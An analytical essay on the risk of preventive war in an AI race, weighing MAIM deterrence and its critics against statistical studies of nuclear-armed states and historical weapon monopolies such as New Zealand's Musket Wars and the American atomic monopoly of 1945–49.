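Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack too early or by mistake. They reply that these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Inspections and agreed warnings would reduce them. This defence is fair, but it means that the threat of sabotage is stabilising only if the inspections exist. The threat could come years before them, because a government can break into a data centre on its own but needs at least one other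 government to agree on inspections.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different problem. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting itself, and that its rivals could escalate if it refused to negotiate. If they are right, sabotage may delay a project more than deter it. Delay is still valuable if it stretches a shift from months to years, because states then have more time to bargain.

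Analysts also disagree about how much warning rivals would get. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to act before the recursion starts, when the evidence is weaker and a mistaken attack is more likely.

Another critique, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is too strong, because any game with a finite number of players and choices has such an equilibrium if the players can choose at random. The more serious worry is that, in equilibrium, states might sometimes cheat and their rivals might sometimes attack countries that had not.

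Better security would protect AI companies from thieves, but it could also undermine MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A company would have to keep out criminals while staying vulnerable to foreign governments, and the same weaknesses could let in both.

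### How large would the shift be?

All of this assumes that a lead in AI would greatly change who could win a war. Fearon doubts that this is true between nuclear powers. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he notes that North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, conflicts between great powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Now they are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

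To escape this, a country with superior AI would have to destroy all of its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same time, using a plan it could never test. The rival could make this harder by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or moving its missile submarines into a large lake, out of reach of enemy ships.

In the bargaining model, if war would cause each side losses worth half the prize, a side as strong as its rival expects to gain nothing by fighting, even if it is about to decline. Fearon concludes that getting to advanced AI first would not bring a large enough military advantage to justify panic or a preventive attack.

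His argument is persuasive about invasion but less so about sabotage. A government that would never risk nuclear war to stop a rival's project might still hack into it, expecting that the rival would not risk nuclear war over a damaged data centre either. The least risky attacks are therefore the most tempting, and they could escalate. Nuclear deterrence also does not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally with them.

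A mistaken belief that power is shifting can also cause an attack. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI. If they think a rival is about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they may attack even if Fearon is right that the rival could not do so. Sarah Kreps therefore regards the long, uncertain period before advanced AI arrives as the main danger, and thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because it leads developers to cut corners on safety and security.

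The worked example favours Brundage on speed and Kreps on transparency. Ending the uncertainty sooner would help if both sides learned that neither was about to dominate. But if one side was, a faster race would leave less time to compensate the other. Rivals also have little reason to be open while racing.

Another approach is to make any shift in power smaller. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country that expects to survive a few months of being behind has less reason to attack. But the same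 resilience would protect a real bid for monopoly, and MAIM depends on such projects being vulnerable.

A fast and hidden change in power is therefore more dangerous than a known and stable inequality. The United States has far more AI compute than China, and both governments know roughly how large the gap is. On Powell's account, that gap gives neither side a reason to attack as long as each side's benefits roughly match its power and neither expects a sudden change. A sudden move towards equality could be more dangerous. If Washington learned that China was about to steal America's best model and run it on a hidden reserve of chips, it might attack to prevent the theft, even though the theft would have made the two countries equal.

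## What does the record of nuclear-armed states show?

Nuclear-armed states have almost never gone to war with each other, but it is hard to show that the weapons are the reason. They have usually gained little by threatening states without nuclear weapons, and several non-nuclear states have gone to war with nuclear-armed opponents anyway.

No two countries have yet fought with matched frontier AI, so nuclear weapons are the closest thing to a large test of whether countries with matched capabilities are less likely to attack each other. Researchers take every pair of countries, year by year, and compare how much conflict occurred when both, one or neither had nuclear weapons.

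### A test with very few cases

In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) counted pair-years from 1954 to 2010, where a pair-year is one pair of countries observed for one year. A conflict score of zero means the pair had no military dispute that year.

| Who had nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One side | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
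| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

The comparison misleadingly makes nuclear pairs look by far the most quarrelsome, because most pairs without nuclear weapons are countries like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. Nuclear pairs also differ greatly. Twenty-five of the 44 had no conflict, including allies such as Britain and France. Going by the averages, five pairs produced more than four-fifths of the conflict, and India and Pakistan alone produced about a quarter.

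Wars are rarer still. Researchers usually count only one between two nuclear states in this period, the Kargil War of 1999, in which India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir and more than 1,000 people died. That is one war in 1,115 pair-years. Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, counts 19 wars between 1945 and 2010 in which neither side had nuclear weapons, or about one for every 27,000 pair-years in the table. The periods don't quite match, and some wars involve several pairs, but at a similar rate we would expect no wars between the nuclear pairs. Their record is impressive only when compared with that of other serious rivals, of which there are few.

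A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* points out that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which can bias estimates of how useful the weapons are for coercion. Estimates of the weapons' effect on war can be biased in the same way, because these states would probably have had more conflict than average even without them.

### Does the bomb on both sides prevent war?

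Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared all pairs of states and found that the odds of war were much lower when both had nuclear weapons. When only one did, disputes and wars were both more likely. If these findings are correct, they would be strong evidence for balance. He also found that nuclear pairs took more risks in minor disputes, which fits the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, limited conventional attacks become safer and may happen more often.

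*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, contradicted much of this evidence. Rauchhaus's analysis had implied that nuclear weapons on both sides made war about 2.7 million times less likely. Bell and Miller reran it with the original data and code and found that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. With methods they considered more suitable, pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Nor did they have more minor conflicts, once Bell and Miller accounted for how much each pair had fought before both sides had nuclear weapons.

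Matched arsenals may still have an effect, because with so few wars to study, even a large effect could easily go undetected. But Bell and Miller also give other reasons for the peace. Conventional war between great powers is very destructive, and most nuclear states are far apart.

They did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one side had nuclear weapons. They think this happens because a state widens its interests after acquiring the weapons and gets into disputes with countries it has never fought before. They found little sign that states relied on nuclear weapons to deter retaliation while attacking stronger enemies. If they are right, a nuclear Iran would be more likely to start new disputes in the Gulf than to attack Israel.

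Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, disputed even this, arguing that Bell and Miller had grouped together pairs of states too different to compare. When Suh used methods that allow for those differences, the emboldening effect was no longer robust, but nuclear-armed states were less likely to be targets of military disputes. That supports deterrence but not necessarily balance, because the only state with the bomb could have the same protection.

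Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control to study three rivalries, building an artificial twin for each instead of pooling thousands of unrelated pairs of countries. The twin for India and Pakistan is a weighted mixture of other pairs, chosen so that its conflicts followed a similar course before Pakistan became a nuclear state. It is 57 per cent Egypt and Israel and 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, with the rest from two Latin American pairs. The twin's later conflicts are an estimate of what would have happened between India and Pakistan if Pakistan had not acquired nuclear weapons.

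| Rivalry | Both sides armed from | Later conflict, compared with the twin |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China–India | 1988 | About the same |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Lower |

Only one of the three rivalries fits the stability-instability paradox, and scholars had already used that one to develop the theory. The North Korean result covers just four years. The India-Pakistan result also needs care, because the scale gives all wars with at least 1,000 deaths the same score. The two countries' wars of 1965 and 1971 were deadlier than Kargil but followed quiet years. The higher score after 1990 therefore reflects more continuous conflict rather than deadlier wars.

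Case studies have not settled the matter either. In 1999, India did not cross the line dividing Kashmir, and Bailo and Goldsmith cite two specialists who explain this in opposite ways. One quotes India's army chief, who said the government wanted international support. The other infers that India feared nuclear escalation.

### Proxy wars and cyberattacks

These studies mostly measured direct conflict between two states. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Indirect conflict includes proxy wars, help for foreign armies, covert action and cyber operations, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*. Matched arsenals may therefore push some of the fighting into other countries instead of ending it. Selection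 may affect this finding too, since states that can afford nuclear weapons can usually also afford to arm rebels in other countries.

Other recent work suggests that the remaining direct conflicts could be fierce. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* presents a mathematical model in which the strength of conventional forces affects how long a war lasts, and therefore how likely an accidental nuclear exchange is. In this model, the nuclear era is more peaceful, but the conflicts that break out may be more aggressive and decisive. Park argues in *Nuclear Opportunism*, based on the conflicts of 2025, that nuclear weapons now embolden states to use limited conventional force. But the conflicts that broke out do not show how many others nuclear weapons prevented.

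### Does sole possession bring concessions?

A monopoly would be dangerous even without a war if its holder could dictate terms to everyone else. Political scientists call this compellence, which means using threats to make an opponent change its behavior. Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, which only has to stop an opponent from acting.

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal examined 36 crises involving at least one nuclear state. According to Downes and Glaser's summary in *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024), they found that a state with the bomb was more likely to prevail against one without it, and that this advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had it. This is close to what advocates of balanced power would hope to find.

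Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, compiled 52 observations from crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that this side would suffer less in a nuclear exchange, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one.

The 52 observations come from 20 crises. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann object that Kroenig counted each confrontation twice, once as a victory for one side and once as a defeat for the other. He also ignored alliances. The Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin crisis of 1961 although the United States had more nuclear weapons, which should count against his theory. But Kroenig also compared the Soviet arsenal with those of Britain and France separately, which added four observations in his favour. Once Sechser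 and Fuhrmann allowed for alliances, the effect of superiority disappeared.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, corrected a coding error in Kroenig's analysis and used a method better suited to small samples. These changes raised the probability of getting so strong a result by chance alone from about 0.3% to about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, was consistently associated with winning. They warn against strong conclusions from so few cases, but the result suggests that a state needs an arsenal that can survive an attack more than it needs one as large as its rival's. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* also found no evidence that having more weapons than a nuclear-armed opponent made that opponent less likely to start a crisis.

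*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) draws on more than 200 threats of military force, made between 1918 and 2001, that demanded a change in the status quo. Sechser and Fuhrmann later added 348 territorial disputes in a book on the subject. Perkovich (2017) reports the results in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*.

| Measure of success | Nuclear-armed states | States without the bomb |
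|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded, against any target | 20% | 32% |
| Threats that succeeded, when the target had no bomb | 16% | 33% |
| Territorial disputes that brought concessions | 35% | 36% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons nuclear threats rarely work. A nuclear attack is a poor way to seize land or change a government. It would also bring an enormous backlash. The target, which is defending what it already has, usually cares more about the outcome than the state making the threat does.

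The percentages rest on few cases. Nuclear-armed states succeeded only ten times, and three of those successes were the same event, in which the United States, Britain and France all threatened Serbia over its artillery around Sarajevo. Few of the threats mentioned nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser find only ten explicit or tacit nuclear threats of this kind since 1945. They consider three of them plausible successes: the American threats against Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and the Soviet threat against China in 1969.

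Success rates can also hide a real advantage because stronger states tend to demand more, as in Powell's bargaining model. A nuclear state that demands a province and gets it one time in five could have more power than a non-nuclear state that demands a border post and gets it one time in three, despite its lower success rate.

Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that a target government that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons can back down before a crisis begins, so the governments that carry on are the most determined. As a result, the nuclear balance cannot predict who wins. The balance should matter much more when the threat comes as a surprise, because the target had no chance to take the threat into account.

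### Why non-nuclear states fight nuclear ones

Avey counts 16 wars between 1945 and 2010 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and 19 in which neither did. There were about a tenth as many pairs of countries of the first kind, so war was far more common among them. Nuclear weapons may not be the cause, because the states that have them include the great powers, which fight more than most countries anyway. But nuclear weapons did not deter every country that lacked them. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

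Avey argues that the weaker side fights in a way that would make a nuclear strike do its opponent more harm than good. In 1973, Egypt believed that Israel was unlikely to use nuclear weapons as long as the war stayed limited, and hoped the United States would restrain Israel. Argentina fought over remote islands and did not threaten Britain itself. Iraq had chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them first, partly because its leaders feared nuclear retaliation.

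This leads to the surprising prediction that a strong country without the bomb has to be more careful than a weak one, because it could do enough damage with ordinary forces to make a nuclear reply worthwhile. The wars Avey lists mostly fit it. The nuclear side was usually much richer, and the typical gap in income per person was three to five times as large as in wars between two non-nuclear states. Israel's wars are the main exception on some measures, since it often fought several countries at once.

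Being the only side with nuclear weapons therefore benefited a state, though it did not make opponents obey. Nuclear states have largely avoided wars that threatened their survival, and their opponents have kept their aims limited. Avey did not examine whether type of government or leaders' personalities also mattered.

### From warheads to AI models

The weakness of nuclear threats is probably poor evidence of how much an AI monopoly could extract. Nuclear threats often fail because carrying them out would be horrifying, but a government can use AI on a small scale. It can read a ministry's email, disable one power station or cut foreign users off from a model, as Washington did in June 2026. Such threats are much easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city. A secret breakthrough in AI could also give a government the advantage of surprise that Downes and Glaser describe.

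Equal AI capabilities might not create the mutual fear that equal nuclear arsenals do. A nuclear state with missiles on submarines can retaliate after losing its cities, but a country that loses its data centres to a cyberattack may have no working AI to retaliate with.

Parity in AI would also be harder to recognise than nuclear parity. Even warheads are difficult to count. Higgins and colleagues cite estimates ranging from practically nothing to 90 weapons for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan, so outsiders could not be sure which side was ahead. AI models are harder to count because a laboratory can keep its best one unreleased and a thief can copy a model without removing it. Nuclear tests at least give researchers a rough date for when a state acquired nuclear weapons, but no comparable event marks when a country's AI becomes as good as its rival's.

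Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons in about eighty years, and one of them, South Africa, later gave them up. By contrast, the best open-weight AI models are about three months behind the best closed ones, and two AI rivals could go from unequal to equal and back within a year. The nuclear studies compare conflict over years or decades, so they provide very little evidence about such rapid shifts, which the theory of preventive war suggests are the most dangerous.

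Unlike nuclear weapons, AI also has civilian uses, so a lead in it can bring income and foreign customers even if its holder never threatens anyone. If Bell and Miller are right that nuclear states get into new disputes because their interests grow, a country whose AI runs banks and hospitals on every continent might get into even more of them. Its rivals would have many more places to put pressure on it without starting a war.

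The finding about indirect conflict may apply best to AI, because cyber operations are already part of such conflict and the strongest models are very good at finding flaws in software. Two countries with equally capable AI might never fight openly but still break into each other's networks every week. The attacks would also harm countries outside the rivalry that used the same software.

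## What happened when one side alone held a decisive weapon?

In New Zealand, the first tribe to own large numbers of muskets attacked its neighbours for about a decade, until the neighbours had muskets too. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but did not attack the Soviet Union. Two cases are too few to show how often monopolists attack, but they show what made attacking attractive to the tribe and unattractive to the United States.

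### Muskets in New Zealand

European ships visited the Bay of Islands, in the far north, more than any other part of New Zealand, so the local tribe, Ngāpuhi, was the first to fight with muskets. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) describes Ngāpuhi's hold on the musket trade as a near monopoly. The few muskets it had at first were of little use. Around 1807, a Ngāpuhi war party with some muskets went to fight Ngāti Whātua, who ambushed it and attacked with hand weapons while it reloaded. Hongi Hika, who later led Ngāpuhi, survived by hiding in a swamp, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*.

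When the large raids began in 1818, most raiders still had no gun. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) describes a party of 800 men with just 35 muskets. One raider recalled taking only four guns to the Cook Strait region in 1819. When defenders climbed their towers to throw stones, three marksmen shot them, and the other defenders thought a god was killing their best fighters. The raiders took the fort against almost no resistance. Surprise and terror mattered more than firepower, because the muskets were cheap and inaccurate and often failed to fire.

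The raids also helped Hongi get more muskets. He put captives to work growing potatoes and preparing flax, which he traded to visiting ships for guns and powder. He took about 2,000 prisoners in 1818 and another 2,000 in 1821. This was a feedback loop like the hardware loop in Sytsma's simulation. European visitors estimated the number of muskets in the Bay of Islands at about 500 in 1820. Their estimates for 1821 ranged from 1,000 to 2,000, including 300 that Hongi had got in Sydney in exchange for presents he had received in England.

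That year he attacked Ngāti Pāoa, near present-day Auckland, with about 1,000 muskets against 100. He defeated the Waikato tribes in 1822 and Te Arawa, at Rotorua, in 1823. Bentley reports that both Ngāti Pāoa and Te Arawa charged the gunmen and at first drove them back. Hongi won by counter-attacking in a traditional wedge formation, which let his men step out to shoot and then withdraw. So even a tenfold lead in muskets might not have been enough without good tactics.

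Nobody knows how many people died in the Musket Wars. Keane, in *Musket wars*, an article in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, thinks that direct and indirect deaths probably came to around 20,000. Pool and Kukutai, in *Population changes, 1769–1840*, suggest perhaps 700 a year from 1810 to 1840, or about the same total. But Chapple (2019), in *250 years after Captain Cook's arrival, we still can't be sure*, finds that published estimates range from 300 to 2,000 a year and lack a coherent method. Over thirty years, those rates would mean 9,000 to 60,000 deaths. The Māori population in 1769 is usually estimated at 100,000, but Chapple thinks it may have been 200,000 or more. Many survivors became slaves or refugees.

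### Did the spread of muskets end the wars?

Muskets spread because the traders who sold them had no reason to protect Ngāpuhi's lead, and the authorities in Sydney did not want to hamper a profitable trade. By 1830, Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Toa, a tribe that had moved south to the Cook Strait region, had a musket for every warrior. Two more tribes were fully armed by 1831, and Waikato by 1832. Ships carried 5,888 muskets from Sydney to New Zealand in 1831 alone. The main tribes of the North Island reached rough equality about 14 years after the first large raids.

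Ngāpuhi lost several battles in the late 1820s and early 1830s, and in 1832 Waikato drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion. Tribes rebuilt their forts with trenches and firing positions behind a double fence, which made them much harder to storm. Joel Polack, a trader who lived in New Zealand in the 1830s, thought people had less to fear from one another because "physical force is on an equal level". Bentley agrees that the spread of good muskets created a new balance of power, in which wars took a heavier toll and were less decisive.

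NZHistory's *End of the wars* gives other causes too: people were tired of war, tribal economies could no longer support it, and missionaries had gained influence. European diseases also contributed. These explanations overlap, because people tire of war sooner when neither side can win quickly. But some fully armed tribes kept fighting. Waikato attacked southern Taranaki in 1834, two years after acquiring a gun for every warrior.

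The latest and most distant attacks also fit the idea that equality in weapons protected people. Ngāti Toa and its allies conquered much of the South Island before the island's main tribe, Ngāi Tahu, had enough muskets to resist. In 1835 two of those allies invaded the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, and devastated the Moriori. The Moriori were pacifists, so this is not clear evidence about weapons, but it suggests that a balance among the larger tribes did not protect people outside it.

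Reaching that balance also caused terrible suffering. Every tribe had to produce enough flax, pork or potatoes to buy guns before someone attacked it, and some Māori starved while their food went to the ships. Anyone who cites the Musket Wars as an argument for equal power has to account for the harm done during the years it took to reach that balance.

The historian Angela Ballara doubts that muskets caused the wars. As NZHistory summarises her view, tribes were avenging old grievances according to custom and would have fought anyway, though less destructively. She and the historian James Belich think the potato contributed more. Women and slaves could grow it, whereas custom required men to cultivate the sweet potato. That freed men to fight for longer, and potatoes fed them on long journeys. Hongi did have a grievance to avenge, since Ngāti Whātua had killed two of his brothers. But Ngāpuhi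 had wanted revenge since about 1807 and did not defeat Ngāti Whātua decisively until 1825, when it had far more guns.

The leading gun owners could also choose not to use their guns. In 1819, Hongi's northern Ngāpuhi fought a southern group under Te Morenga, another leader with muskets. Keane writes that both sides used traditional weapons because they were close relatives and wanted to avoid many deaths.

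### Attacking before others catch up

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) explains the raids as preventive war. On this account, Ngāpuhi and other early owners knew that European ships would soon sell muskets to everyone, so they attacked while they still had the advantage. The paper uses a bargaining model like Powell's but adds uncertainty about when, or whether, a new weapon will spread.

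Suppose A has the weapon and B does not. B then has the same commitment problem as the rising state in Powell's model. With their formula slightly rearranged, A attacks if

λ × δ / (1 − δ) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂ − *c*) > 1 − *p*₁ + *a*

λ is the chance that B gets the weapon in the next round, and δ is the discount factor, as before. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ while it alone has the weapon and *p*₂ once both have it. War does damage *a* to A in each round and damage *c* to the two sides together. The left side is what A expects to lose when B catches up, after allowing for the damage from war. The right side is the most that B can give A in one round beyond what A would get by fighting.

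For example, suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and a 50 per cent chance once both sides have it. If war costs each side 0.1 and δ is 0.9, A attacks when B's chance of catching up is above 11 per cent a round. If that chance is 5 per cent, B can still avoid war by making concessions. A never attacks if the weapon changes its chances of winning by less than 20 percentage points, the combined cost of war.

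A rival's chance of catching up usually rises with time, so the side that holds the weapon may put off a war until the rival is close to success. During the delay, the rival may get lucky and finish first. This gives it good reason to hide its progress, even when everyone knows it is trying to catch up.

War can also start before either side has the weapon, and it is more likely when one side is expected to get it first. Suppose A and B are equally strong and each would have a 90 per cent chance of winning with a monopoly. If both are equally likely to get the weapon next round, neither expects its chance of winning to fall, so neither attacks. If A instead has a 5 per cent chance of getting it and B a 40 per cent chance, A's chance of winning will fall by 14 percentage points on average in a single round. With the same costs and patience as in the earlier example, A attacks at once if it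 expects B to start a war as soon as B has the weapon, but not if it expects B to leave it alone.

Bas and Coe illustrate this with the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel was much closer to a nuclear weapon than Egypt. Some historians think Israel interpreted Egyptian troop movements as the start of an attack on its reactor and struck first. Bas and Coe acknowledge that others disagree.

The model supports part of the case for balance, because neither side in an even race has a reason to attack in advance. But one side may still finish first, and then the temptation to protect a monopoly returns.

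For the Musket Wars, the preventive explanation is plausible but not well documented. Bas and Coe quote no Māori leader who wanted to attack before others had guns, whereas there is direct evidence that tribes fought for revenge and to take captives. The attacks also didn't stop muskets from spreading, since they gave every tribe that heard about them a new reason to buy muskets.

### What American planners thought the bomb could do

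The American atomic monopoly was much weaker than it looked from outside. The historian David Rosenberg counted nine American atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In 1948 the United States had only about 30 aircraft equipped to drop them.

American war plans still assumed a long fight. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of them, beginning with Pincher in 1946. Planners thought of the atomic bomb as a better way to do what bombers had done to Germany and Japan. Bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India against Soviet factories, refineries and railways while the United States mobilised for a possible invasion. Planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. The first plan involved withdrawing from the continent, but by 1948 planners wanted to hold the Soviets at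 the Rhine, partly to keep European allies united.

In 1949 a committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but thought they might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. The United States therefore had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet built but not a decisive strategic advantage.

The Berlin blockade had already shown the limits of the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes to the western sectors of the city. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. It and its allies supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly may still have deterred more serious aggression. Bas and Coe cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg's view that Stalin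 took care not to provoke a war before he had the bomb and became much more aggressive afterwards, approving North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The blockade fits that view poorly, although Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes.

### Who wanted a preventive war?

Preventive war never became official policy, but some senior officials supported it. In December 1947, a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised that America must be ready to strike before an enemy could do the country serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that the president should consider this advice and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of the board, strongly advocated preventive war in a classified memo in 1948.

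The best-known public appeals for preventive war came only in 1950, after the U.S. nuclear monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, then told an interviewer that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, and he lost his post.

President Truman later wrote that war does not prevent anything "except peace". His memoirs are not the best evidence of what he thought at the time, and Gentile warns that Truman applied later ideas about deterrence to the 1940s in them. In a private note from June 1946, which Bas and Coe quote, Truman imagined building plenty of atomic bombs and told himself to "drop one on Stalin". The note was probably an outburst rather than a plan, but it makes principle alone a less convincing explanation for his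 restraint.

### How long would the monopoly last?

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. The table shows some of the forecasts that the historian Michael Gordin collected in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–65, if built in complete secrecy |
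| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Less than a year before the test, the CIA's estimate of the most likely date was almost four years too late.

People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought the Soviet economy was too badly damaged to build the factories a bomb required. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, which did delay the Soviet project, but did not foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would force the country to overcome them. Groves also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project, although he knew more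 about them than anyone else.

Many forecasters predicted that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in five years, and they kept giving the same estimate as the years passed. They often did not specify whether they meant a first test or a usable stockpile, so their agreement meant little. Soviet statements were no help either. In 1947 the foreign minister, Molotov, hinted that his country already knew the secret of the bomb, but he had reason to say so whether or not it was close to having one.

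Gordin considers this easier than forecasting artificial general intelligence, because the Americans were watching one rival and already knew how to build the weapon. Governments trying to judge a competitor's progress in AI have to watch several companies and cannot be sure what they are looking for.

### Why the United States held back

Historians usually attribute American restraint to the losses a war would have brought. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945 and had few bombs, poor intelligence about Soviet targets and no way to stop a Soviet advance into Western Europe. It might have destroyed many Soviet factories and still lost the allies the attack was meant to protect.

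But some of these weaknesses were a choice. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of war in Korea, the United States built up its forces in about two years. Bas and Coe argue that it could have done so from 1946 to 1948, which would have greatly reduced its losses in a preventive war. They suggest that American leaders saw no hurry because those leaders expected the monopoly to last until about 1953. On this view, the United States was postponing the decision to attack rather than ruling it out, and the Soviet Union built its bomb before the United States was ready.

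Others stress morality. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that most Americans would not have supported an unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians, and that officials knew it. Gentile finds that the ideal of never striking first led many advocates of a first strike to hint at it instead of openly calling for it. Bas and Coe admit that they cannot settle the role of morality with their model, because a government that thinks it can wait will also find it easy to express moral doubts.

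The likely toll of a war best explains why the United States did not attack in any given month, since it was never ready to win quickly. The forecasts help to explain why it did not get ready. They do not explain why it still held back in 1950, when the Soviet Union was only beginning to build a stockpile. By then, however, an attack would have risked some retaliation, and the American build-up had barely started. The role of principle is the hardest to judge, because no president ever faced an imminent Soviet bomb while having an easy way to stop it. A future leader in AI might face that choice if it could sabotage a rival's data centre without starting a war.

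### Trying to give up a monopoly by treaty

The United States also considered sharing control of the technology. In March 1946 an official committee, advised by scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. The Baruch Plan added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing inspection.

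Either order required one side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no way to check that the Soviets were not building any. Both sides faced a commitment problem. A treaty that moved in small, matched steps would have reduced it but not removed it, because the United States would still have known how to make bombs after destroying the ones it had.

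The talks failed by the end of the year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two countries distrusted each other and had different goals and conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, the American government had already given up any hope it had.

The forecasts probably made agreement harder too. A government that expects to keep its monopoly for many years will demand large concessions for giving it up, while a rival that expects to end the monopoly soon will offer little. The best time to trade away a lead may therefore be when both sides expect it to end at about the same time, though by then the lead is worth less to the holder and the rival has less reason to accept inspections.

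Zaidi and Dafoe also take some encouragement from the episode. Influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up, and a plan that would normally have seemed naive became official policy. They warn that support for such plans can be shallow or cynical, and that this is only one case. An AI treaty would also face problems that Baruch did not. Private companies build most AI, and nobody has found a point at which better AI stops being useful, whereas extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to retaliate.

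### What changes when the weapon is software

The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project during the war but did not test a bomb until 1949, because even with the design it had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. But someone who steals the parameters of an AI model can run it the same day if they have enough chips. A lead in AI could therefore end without warning, and in Bas and Coe's model, the side that holds a weapon is more willing to attack when a rival is likely to copy it soon.

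There is an exception when the weapon spreads very quickly. Bas and Coe assume that the holder can act before its rival has a chance to get the weapon, but they note that war might be averted if the rival could get it before an attack was ready. Similarly, an AI model that leaks within a week of being trained gives its developer almost no time to exploit a monopoly. The dangerous case is a lead that lasts long enough to use but is clearly about to end.

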